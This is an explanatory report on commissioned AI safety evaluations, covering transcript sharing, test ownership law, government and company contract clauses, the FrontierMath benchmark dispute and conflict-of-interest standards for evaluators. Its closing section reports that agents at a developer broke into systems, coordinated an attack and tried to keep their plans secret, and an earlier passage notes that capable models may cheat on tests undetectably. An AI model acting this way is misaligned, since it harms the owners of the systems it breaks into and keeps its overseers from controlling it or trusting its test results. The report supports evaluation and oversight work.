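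The AAIMES Network recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know about specific weaknesses. If the questions are too dangerous to share, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and validated them, and perhaps provide made-up examples. Those examples are weak evidence of the real questions' quality, because the evaluator can take more care over a few examples than it took over the full set.

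Summaries need care too. A list of the questions that a model failed could tell an attacker which steps of a process are hardest.

The client's best option is usually to have someone with the right clearance inspect a random sample of the transcripts. The contract can specify that the reviewer reports only how many transcripts they read, how many had the wrong score, and whether the transcripts support the evaluator's conclusion. The client can then decide, without seeing any of the dangerous material, whether to accept the work. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, since few people are likely to have the clearance, the scientific knowledge, experience of AI testing and no connection to either side.

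### Studies with human participants

In studies that compare how well people work with and without AI, screen recordings are good evidence that nobody in the group without AI secretly used it. But they may also show private messages or medical appointments, and participants may not have agreed to let an AI company see the recordings.

Removing names often isn't enough to make data anonymous. In a study of 40 virologists, a person's country, employer and years of experience might identify them, and EU law still treats data as personal if someone could reasonably work out who it describes. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out personal information as a step in preparing logs. But if the evaluator cuts every private detail from a screen recording, it may also cut the evidence that the person used a chatbot.

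The evaluator can instead give the client a table with one row per participant, showing a random identifier, the group and the score. The client can recalculate the result from this table. To check that the participants exist, an independent reviewer can visit the evaluator and compare some of the rows with consent forms, payment records and recordings, without taking copies. If the evaluator had invented ten of 200 participants, a random sample of 50 rows would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The consent form should mention this reviewer, because it may be hard to reach everyone for permission later.

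### Judgements that experts dispute

Sometimes the client can see all the evidence and still not know whether the evaluator's conclusion is right. Suppose two biologists read the same 100 transcripts and each marks ten as dangerous, but only five transcripts are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100, but they would agree on 82 on average if each had marked ten at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82).

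Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here that gives (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A client that used the second biologist to check the first would reject half of the first's findings, even if both had worked carefully. Mohl and colleagues had the same difficulty with their human graders, who often had reasonable disagreements about whether a test was flawed.

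AI markers don't settle such disputes. RAND tested several on open-ended answers and reported average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, though the best one did at least as well as a small group of non-experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o marked papers that AI models had written for a Polish legal exam. It gave much higher marks than the human examiners did, mainly because it scored the papers higher for their use of legal provisions and the flow of their logic. GPT-4o is an old model, but a newer one could also give fluent answers higher marks than correct ones.

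The contract can specify how the experts should work, even though it can't specify the right answer. At least two experts should score each transcript independently, without knowing which model wrote it. The evaluator should keep the original scores even if the experts change their minds after discussing them. In the example, the evaluator could then report that both biologists considered five transcripts dangerous and at least one considered 15 dangerous, which tells the client more than a single agreed figure of ten.

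### Models that nobody can run any more

Repeating an evaluation to check it requires the same version of the model, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should keep access to a version after the developer replaces it. Keeping access also makes it harder for the developer to publish only its best results.

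A developer may have good reasons to withdraw a model quickly, especially a version without safeguards. The main expense of keeping a model available is running it, because answering questions ties up servers that could be serving customers. Storing it is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The contract could require the developer to keep the exact model version and its server settings for 90 days after delivery, and to rerun the model if either side asks. A 100-run repeat like the one costed earlier would need the servers only briefly. After the 90 days, marking the saved outputs again could still reveal a marking error, but not a fault in how the evaluator ran the model.

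### Letting someone else look

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict over secrecy as a "mutual privacy problem", which exists when each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need details of how the developer trained the model, while the developer wants proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which could mean seeing the evaluator's secret questions.

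A neutral reviewer can see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work for several AI companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

The reviewer can also inspect material on the evaluator's premises, so that no copies leave the building. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file the visitor opens. But the host can influence what the visitor sees. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.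 OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A reviewer visiting an evaluator can reduce the host's influence by choosing files at random after arriving, from a list the evaluator committed to earlier.

With secure joint computation, two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. One method, private set intersection, could check whether a developer's training data contains the evaluator's secret questions:

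1. The evaluator converts each question into a number h with a standard hash formula. It raises h to a secret power a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, and sends the result to the developer.
2. The developer raises each of these numbers to its own secret power b in the same way, shuffles them and sends them back. It also converts each passage of its training data into a number g and sends g raised to the power b.
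3. The evaluator raises the developer's numbers to the power a. It now has h^(ab) for every question and g^(ab) for every passage, and it counts the matches.

The order in which the two sides apply their secret powers doesn't matter, so identical texts produce identical numbers. Neither side can feasibly undo the other's power, so the evaluator learns how many questions appear in the training data but not which ones. The method would miss reworded questions, and the developer could cheat by leaving out the matching passages.

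Secure enclaves can hide a whole test and a whole model, but they are slow and have other drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that hid the model's parameters but revealed its architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone must be online at the same time to use an enclave.

### What better tools can't fix

Better tools could solve most of the problem of long transcripts. An honest evaluator and its client both benefit from tools that read transcripts more accurately, and neither has to reveal a secret to use them. AISI expects that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, so the tools will have to keep improving.

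Tools can make sharing secrets safer, but they can't make a developer willing to share them. A developer might refuse an inspection because it fears a leak or because it fears what the inspector will find, and outsiders can't tell which. If the evaluator offers a method that protects the developer's secrets and the developer still refuses, fear of a leak becomes a less believable explanation.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer can reject an evaluator's terms, usually without penalty. It would have taken a stronger contract or a legal duty, not software, to stop OpenAI from limiting the questions in the Hugging Face investigation or removing material from the report. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written law could force developers to give evaluators access that seriously weakens the security of their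 models.

Experts can disagree about an output even when everyone is honest and nothing is secret. Two biologists may disagree about whether a transcript is dangerous, because nobody knows how much its instructions would help a novice. Giving novices a harmless version of the task could provide some evidence, but that would be a new study, which the client would have to pay for separately.

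## Who owns commissioned tests, transcripts and reports?

Suppose the developer in the 4,000-run example contract accepts the work and pays the full $400,000. It now has the tasks, transcripts and report on its servers. But if the contract doesn't cover ownership, US law would probably leave the copyright in the tasks and the report with the evaluator. The evaluator could then sell the same 400 tasks to the developer's competitors, unless it had promised to keep them secret.

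### Copies, copyrights, secrets and licences

A client can have a copy of a test without owning its copyright. Under the statute reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, giving the client a copy transfers no rights in the work, and a client who acquires the copyright doesn't automatically get a copy.

A client could own the copyright in all 4,000 transcripts but might be unable to inspect them if the evaluator had the only files. The contract therefore needs a delivery clause as well as an ownership clause. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the revised rulebook for US federal purchasing, also treats the two separately. Its data-rights clauses cover only who may use the data, so each contract must separately list what the contractor has to deliver.

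Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying, adapting or publishing a work. It protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, facts or methods. So anyone who learns that a model scored 38% can repeat the figure, and a rival evaluator that learns how a test works can write its own tasks using the same method.

Under US federal law, a trade secret can cover facts and methods that are valuable because they aren't generally known, as long as their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Unpublished test questions fit this description well. But the protection ends if the questions become public, and it doesn't stop someone else from coming up with the same ones independently. If the client and the evaluator both know the questions, the contract has to settle which of them may tell anyone else.

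A licence is permission to use something that someone else owns. It can be narrow, such as permission to run a harness on the client's own models for a year, or so broad that it is nearly as good as ownership. In the US, a signed, written, non-exclusive licence prevails over a later transfer of the copyright, so a client with such a licence could go on using the evaluator's tests even if the evaluator sold them to one of the client's competitors. The same rule would protect an evaluator that had assigned its tests to the client but kept permission to use them (a licence-back).

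### Who owns the work if the contract is silent

The author of a work is normally the first owner of its copyright, and paying for the work doesn't change that. Transferring the copyright requires a written document signed by the owner. Without one, a court might decide that the client has an implied licence to use the tests for their original purpose, but the client couldn't use copyright to stop the evaluator from reusing them.

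When employees create something as part of their jobs, their employer counts as the author, so an evaluator owns what its staff write. Freelance biologists or mathematicians who write test questions own their work until they sign it over. An evaluator that forgets to get their signatures may promise its client rights that it doesn't have.

An embedded evaluator's staff can spend months working inside the developer's company, but a court would be unlikely to treat them as the developer's employees if they stay on the evaluator's payroll and the developer can't give them unrelated work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* lists questions that help decide whether someone is an employee, such as who provides the workplace and tools, who sets the hours, and who pays benefits.

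A client and contractor can agree that the client is the author of a commissioned work from the start if it qualifies as a "work made for hire". Both sides must sign a written agreement that expressly calls it that, and the work must belong to one of nine categories. These include translations, atlases, parts of films, compilations, "a test" and "answer material for a test", but not software or reports.

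| Material | Likely owner of the US copyright if the contract is silent | Could a made-for-hire clause give it to the client? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The evaluator, or the freelancers who wrote them | Probably |
| Harness | The evaluator | Almost certainly not |
| Transcripts | The evaluator, for its own instructions and notes; probably nobody, for the model's replies | Only for a creative selection that counts as a compilation |
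| Scores | Nobody, because individual scores are facts | No |
| Report | The evaluator | Usually not |
| Background material (tools, tests and methods from before the contract) | Whoever owned it already | No |

No court appears to have decided whether an AI benchmark is "a test", and the Copyright Act doesn't define the word. A set of questions that measures ability fits its ordinary meaning, and nothing in the list requires the test-taker to be human. An evaluator that wanted to keep the copyright in its questions could argue that Congress wrote the list in 1976 with exams for people in mind. The U.S. Copyright Office's "secure test" category has little bearing on who owns a benchmark, because it concerns how people register confidential exams. It covers supervised exams at specified centres on scheduled dates, and a question bank doesn't qualify.

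The 400 software-repair tasks in the example contract are a harder case than 400 written questions. The instructions look like a test, and the known correct repairs look like answer material. But each task also includes a faulty program and a program that marks the repair, and a court might decide that these are software and belong to the evaluator.

Owning the copyright in test questions may give a client little protection. *Exams©* notes that three federal appeals courts have supported copyright in exam questions, though its author is sceptical because a question's function isn't to convey information. Copyright in mathematical problems is especially easy to get around. It covers the wording, so a developer could restate the same problem in different words and train its model on that.

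A harness that the evaluator wrote from scratch doesn't fit any of the nine categories. The closest is a compilation, an original arrangement of existing material. That might describe a bundle of existing test programs, but not new code. If the contract only calls the harness a work made for hire, the evaluator will probably still own it.

The best argument for a report is that it is a "supplementary work", meaning a work prepared for publication as an addition to another author's work, for instance to explain or comment on it. An outside evaluator's appendix to a developer's system card might qualify, but a private report to the developer wouldn't, because nobody prepared it for publication.

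Lawyers usually deal with these doubts by adding a second clause, in which the evaluator assigns to the client any copyright that the made-for-hire clause doesn't cover. That protects the client but can take too much from the evaluator. Suppose 100 of the 400 tasks come from a bank that the evaluator built years earlier. If the evaluator assigns the copyright in "all deliverables", it may need the client's permission to use those 100 tasks on another company's model. The evaluator should list its background material in the contract and license it to the client rather than assign it.

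The list also needs a rule for improvements. If the evaluator fixes a bug in its old harness during the project, few clients would want to own the fix separately. Federal contracts treat minor modifications to a contractor's privately developed software the same way as the original, and private contracts could do the same.

### Commissioned work in Britain and the EU

Britain has no equivalent of the made-for-hire list. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, employers normally own what their employees write at work, and independent contractors own their work until they sign it over.

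The High Court applied this rule in *Ray v Classic FM* (1998). The radio station had hired Robin Ray, a music expert, as a consultant to classify its recordings, and it later wanted to license the resulting database to stations abroad. The court held that Ray owned the copyright in his catalogue and that the station had only an implied licence to use it for broadcasting in Britain. A developer that commissioned a test for its own safety work could likewise have no right to sell it.

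EU countries have their own rules on commissioned works, but they share a separate right that protects databases. The 1996 Database Directive gives this right to a database's maker if they have made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. The contents don't have to be creative, so the right might protect a collection of scores or model-written transcripts that copyright doesn't cover.

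The database right could also favour the client. The directive's preamble describes the maker as the person who takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and it excludes subcontractors. A client that ordered and paid for a database of test results would have a good claim to be its maker, but an evaluator that built a question bank at its own expense would have the better claim to be the maker of that bank.

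However, investment in creating new data doesn't count towards the EU database right. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that British horse racing's governing body couldn't rely on the resources it had used to draw up lists of runners. Money spent on writing test questions probably doesn't count for the same reason. Transcripts are less clear, because an evaluator could be seen as either creating data or recording how a model behaves. A purely American client also can't claim the EU right. Britain has a similar right for its own database makers.

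### Transcripts that a model wrote

Most of the text in a transcript may come from the model, and US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright registration for a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of a model's output.

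An evaluator has an even weaker claim to the model's output than someone who prompts a model for a picture, because the evaluator is trying to find out what the model will do by itself. The evaluator would own the copyright in its instructions and in any notes its staff added. The model's replies probably belong to nobody, and error messages or extracts from existing software may belong to someone outside the contract.

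A clause that assigns "all copyright in the transcripts" to the client may therefore transfer very little. The client's control depends more on having the files and on the evaluator's promise to keep them confidential. That promise wouldn't bind a journalist who lawfully obtained a transcript, and the client probably couldn't use copyright to stop the journalist from quoting the model's replies.

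British law goes further in protecting work without a human author. Under the 1988 Act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and the copyright lasts 50 years. The author of a transcript could be the evaluator that designed the task and started the run, or the developer that built the model.

The High Court considered a similar question in *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), about the images that a computer game displays during play. It decided that the programmer, not the player, had made the necessary arrangements. A developer could compare itself to the programmer, but an evaluator that designs the task, tools and test environment does much more than a player, so the comparison is far from decisive. The rule may not last, since the government has consulted on abolishing it. The parties can avoid the question with a contract that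 assigns any rights to one side and gives the other a licence.

### What US government contracts provide

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), clause 52.227-14, gives the government "unlimited rights" in all recorded information that the contractor first produces under the contract. The government can use or publish the transcripts, scores and report for any purpose, but it doesn't automatically own the copyright.

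The contractor can also publish this material unless the law, the contract or a restrictive marking on material it received forbids it. It can claim copyright in articles for academic or professional journals without asking, but it needs written permission to claim copyright in other new work. An evaluator may therefore be free to publish its report but still need permission to claim copyright in it.

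The clause is less helpful if an agency wants to inspect the evaluator's tools. A contractor can withhold confidential software and data that it developed at its own expense, as long as it identifies them and provides basic information about what they do. The agency might receive all 4,000 transcripts but not the code for the harness that produced them.

Several optional terms address this problem. Alternates II and III let the agency demand the withheld data and software, subject to limits on how it uses and shares them. Alternate V lets officials inspect the withheld material at the contractor's premises for up to three years after acceptance. They may do so to evaluate how well the contractor did the work, among other purposes. This would suit an evaluator that keeps its test questions secret. If the contractor shows that a particular inspector might have a conflict of interest, the agency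 must send someone else.

Another clause, 52.227-16 in the FAR Council's *RFO Part 27 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), lets an agency order additional data for three years after acceptance. The order can cover any data that the contractor first produced or specifically used in the work, so an agency that bought only a report could still order the transcripts if it discovered a problem in that time. The agency has to pay for converting, copying and delivering the data, and it can't use this clause to get material that the contractor is entitled to withhold.

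If an evaluator delivers secret questions without a restrictive marking, the government can treat them as data it may publish. The evaluator has six months to ask for permission to add the marking, and it must show that it left the marking off by mistake. That won't help if someone outside the government has already received the questions without restrictions.

The government has much more control under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007), clause 52.227-17. The contractor can't use or publish the new material without written permission, unless the contract provides otherwise, and the government can order it to assign the copyright. The contractor must also cover certain legal claims against the government, such as claims that the material is libelous or breaches someone's privacy.

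The choice between these clauses could decide whether the public learns about a dangerous model. The FAR Council tells agencies to use the stricter clause in contracts that mainly produce data for the government's internal use. Its examples include investigatory reports and data whose early release could harm regulation or enforcement, though the second example excludes research and experimental work. An agency could describe a test for dangerous abilities as either an investigation or research. An evaluator that wants to publish should settle which clause applies before signing, and ask for a specific right to publish if it is the stricter one.

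The federal purchasing overhaul has left both clauses with their old wording and dates. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-26 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 27* (2026) requires the department's contracting offices to follow the new model text. The four formal rules described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) don't cover the part on data rights. The Defense Department has separate rules. Under a special-works clause in the DFARS, its supplement to the main regulation, contractors assign the copyright in new works they have to deliver.

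### How the European Commission and NIST divide the rights

The European Commission normally takes ownership of the work it commissions. Under its model service contract, the EU acquires the results and the rights in them when the Commission approves the work, which can also trigger payment. The contractor keeps its background material but licenses it to the EU. An evaluator that builds a test for the AI Office on these terms would need the Commission's permission to use the new parts elsewhere. That fits the Office's request for tools "private to the Commission", but it could stop the evaluator from using its best test for another government.

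The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out what each party may do with the records instead of assigning ownership of them. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) studies how people interact with chatbots that outside organisations submit. Each chatbot runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through NIST's website. The terms are in NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, which expires on 1 February 2027.

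The agreement labels the chatbot's replies "non-proprietary", but the software and passwords that connect the chatbot to NIST remain proprietary. NIST must delete both within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one copy to show it followed the rules.

NIST and the chatbot's provider may both record the conversations, but they have different rights to publish them. NIST can release anonymised conversations, scores and questionnaire answers, and share them with other organisations in the programme. The provider can release only its own chatbot's replies, not what the users typed, and only after the project ends.

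The agreement doesn't assign ownership of the logs. NIST keeps the rights to its employees' inventions, but otherwise the agreement mainly covers who may keep and publish what. This avoids the difficult question of whether anyone owns a chatbot's replies.

A provider can withdraw from NIST's ARIA programme with 30 days' notice, but NIST can keep using the replies it already has, so a company that dislikes its early results can't take the evidence back. This term would be useful in commercial evaluations, where a developer might end a contract as soon as the findings turned bad. However, ARIA is an exploratory research programme that doesn't certify products or test them for regulators, so a company may accept these terms more readily than it would in a test that could delay a launch.

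Private contracts, such as OpenAI's terms for its suppliers, can divide the same rights very differently.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematical problems. Epoch kept most of the problems unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch released a revised version of its paper at the same time, thanking OpenAI for its support. The public learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

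Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set (a set that an evaluator withholds, at least partly, so that a developer can't train on it).
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
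- Epoch can't show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- OpenAI also owns the 50 holdout problems and receives the questions, but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the terms.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement.

Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. The contract delayed any public mention of OpenAI, but Epoch acknowledges that it could have told contributors all along that an AI company was the sponsor, but told only some of them.

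That omission mattered because some mathematicians might have refused to help a developer improve its models. If the contributors were freelancers, Epoch would have needed their signatures to give OpenAI ownership of the problems. But a weakness in ordinary copyright paperwork is that a mathematician could sign a valid transfer to Epoch without knowing who would end up with the rights.

### The objection that OpenAI owned its own exam

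In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets every possible exam question in advance and plenty of help with the answers. He argued that the holdout set was an illusion, because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI's rivals couldn't prepare in the same way, since Epoch wasn't allowed to show them the problems.

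OpenAI could gain an advantage even without training o3 on the problems. A developer that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to use the material for training. That agreement wouldn't have prohibited using the benchmark to choose between versions.

Epoch replied that clients normally own the work they commission, and that it had needed a large budget to create problems of this quality. It also pointed out that it could test any model independently, including on problems whose solutions no developer had. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test.

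Romer was right that withholding solutions is a much weaker safeguard than withholding questions. Cheating takes more work without the solutions, since OpenAI would have to solve the problems first, but a company with its resources could do that. Keeping the questions secret would have been safer, but mainly for the first test, because running it would have sent the questions through OpenAI's servers.

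The holdout set was also too small to detect a modest advantage. If a model's true success rate was 25% on both the 50 holdout problems and the other 250, and it attempted each problem once, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be √(0.1875/50 + 0.1875/250), or 6.7 percentage points. In 95% of cases, the gap due to chance would be no more than about 13 points. The holdout set could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it probably wouldn't reveal that preparation had raised a score from 25% to 32%.

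Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI wouldn't let Epoch test o3 independently. In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This showed that Epoch's right to test and publish had practical value, even though OpenAI owned the benchmark. It didn't prove that OpenAI's 25% was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, a different set of problems, and probably more computing power.

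OpenAI later paid for 50 even harder problems. Epoch made two public and withheld 20 of the other 48 from OpenAI. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, the model solved ten of the 20 withheld problems and five of the 28 that OpenAI had. If access had greatly helped the model, it would more likely have done better on the problems OpenAI had, though the two groups may not have been equally hard.

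Epoch has promised to tell future contributors, before they take part, who is funding a benchmark and who will have access to it. The original contract could also have let OpenAI pay for FrontierMath and own the copyright from the start, but receive the problems only after Epoch had tested o3 and published the score.

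## What may evaluators keep and publish under AI companies' contracts?

Epoch could publish its own FrontierMath results whether or not OpenAI liked them. The terms OpenAI has disclosed for safety evaluators are more restrictive. Suppose those terms applied to the 4,000-run example contract, in which the model scored 38% and the developer had hoped for 55%. The developer would still have to pay, because acceptance doesn't depend on the findings, but it could stop the evaluator from telling anyone the score.

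### What OpenAI's published clauses allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts consist of a research clause, a confidentiality clause and a set of exceptions.

The research clause lets the evaluator use its work product for research, academic publication and education. The evaluator "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, so the wording works whether the evaluator kept its copyright or transferred it to OpenAI under another clause. There are three conditions:

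- The use can't be commercial. An evaluator could write an academic paper using its 400 tasks, but it couldn't use them in a paid test of another company's model.
- The evaluator can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission in advance.
- The evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before any publication or disclosure.

Because of the last condition, the evaluator needs approval even for a paper that contains nothing confidential.

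The confidentiality clause covers information about OpenAI, the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product, so little would fall outside it. An evaluator that discovers a fault in a model must therefore treat it as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may also be unable to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report, because that requirement is one of the agreement's terms.

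The evaluator can use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI. Read literally, this restriction would cancel the research clause, which is presumably meant as an exception. The confidentiality clause also exempts information that is already public, that came legitimately from someone else, or that the evaluator can show it already had. An evaluator that brings its own tests should therefore keep dated hashes of them, in case it has to prove they predate the contract.

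The remaining excerpt is less restrictive. It uses the terms "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" for the evaluator instead of "Supplier", which suggests it comes from a different kind of agreement. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A researcher can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the model that the public can use. The researcher can also disclose whatever a law or court requires, but must try to limit how much becomes public. None of the excerpts has an exception for an evaluator that voluntarily warns a regulator.

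### Before and after a model's release

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in March, with and without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI releases the model in May. The research clause defines a model as non-public if the public can't use it on the "proposed publication date", so the date of the test doesn't matter. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, so releasing one version in May doesn't make an earlier snapshot or the version without safeguards public.

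| What the evaluator wants to publish | In April | In June, under the research and confidentiality clauses | In June, under the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of the version that OpenAI released | Needs approval | Needs approval | Free to publish in non-commercial research |
| The score of a version that OpenAI never released | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval, probably until two years have passed |
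| A new score from running its own older tests on the public model | Not yet possible | Probably free to publish | Free to publish in non-commercial research |

The two-year limit is uncertain because the period starts when one side discloses information to the other, and it is unclear from the excerpt how that applies to something the evaluator discovered itself. OpenAI could also argue that a finding reveals a trade secret, for instance by showing how the company trains its models.

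A model's public release therefore helps least with some of the most important safety findings. Publishing results from a version without safeguards, for example, would still need approval, because that version normally stays private. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by keeping its tests as background material and repeating them on the public model at its own expense, much as Epoch did with o3. Repeating the tests could confirm a score, but not a discovery about training or how OpenAI uses the model internally.

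The excerpts, which OpenAI calls "illustrative", omit the clause on who owns the work, any deadline for OpenAI to answer a request for approval, and the grounds on which it can refuse. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the research clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular. Outsiders can't tell how often it has refused, because a refused report would leave no public trace.

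### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published a competing set of terms, the AEF-1 standard, in December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the group's founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

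METR's Frontier Risk Report, an early use of the standard, shows how an evaluator can handle redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR stated at the top of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether an evaluation meets a standard like this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a range of evaluation projects, but had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were private.

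The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which Geoffrey Hinton signed. The signatories ask for nearly the opposite of OpenAI's published clauses. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could disclose what access they had and the broader terms of the work. Companies would narrow their non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and promise not to retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits. Funding arrangements would protect evaluators that reported bad news.

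The signatories accept some redaction to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They say the redaction process should be "time-limited", but not how long it should last or who should settle disputes. They also leave unclear whether the limit applies to the company's review or to the redactions. If it applies only to the review, a company could still redact text permanently.

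### Gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules

AEF-1's checklist asks whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone could answer no a month after leaving the developer, or while considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too; PNAS, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

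In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's AI research, for example, the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment even though, according to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures section of its report. But a less candid evaluator could have answered the checklist's employment question truthfully without mentioning the talks.

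The rule on control has a similar gap, because it covers only the developer whose system is tested. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the rule on control wouldn't prevent the arrangement even if the stake gave Anthropic control of Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether it does. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

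Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 deals with family, friends and colleagues, and with donors who have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. People involved in the project had recommended the standard to Bak-Coleman after an earlier critical post. The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms by 5 December, two days after they came out.

The Forum could fix several of these problems by adding questions about recent jobs, pending offers and donors' investments. Requiring disclosure would be more sensible than banning everyone with a past connection, because few people have the necessary expertise. But Bak-Coleman also warns that an evaluator may soften its findings because it wants to be invited back, and no checklist can solve that problem.

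### Redaction in the Hugging Face investigation

That pressure affected the most prominent outside investigation of an AI company so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices looking into the Hugging Face incident, but made three visits. The researchers told OpenAI that the data had gaps, but a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, according to Reuters.

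METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set that limit, although its agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. METR's researchers didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope.

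OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. For each redaction, METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe what was removed (METR, 2026). At the top of the report, METR states whether OpenAI removed anything important that they couldn't agree how to describe. METR writes there that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

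That statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the draft. It could be true even if OpenAI never showed the researchers an important transcript, or if the most revealing events took place in June.

The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These changes can matter because readers may react very differently to a finding in the opening summary than to the same finding on page 70. Reuters reports that the researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

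OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen. The researchers had a reasonable, public-spirited motive, since a harsher report might have prevented an outside investigation of the next incident. The report was still hardly gentle, and it revealed how the agents had coordinated their attack and tried to keep their plans secret. But readers can't compare it with the report the researchers would have written if they had been certain of being invited back.

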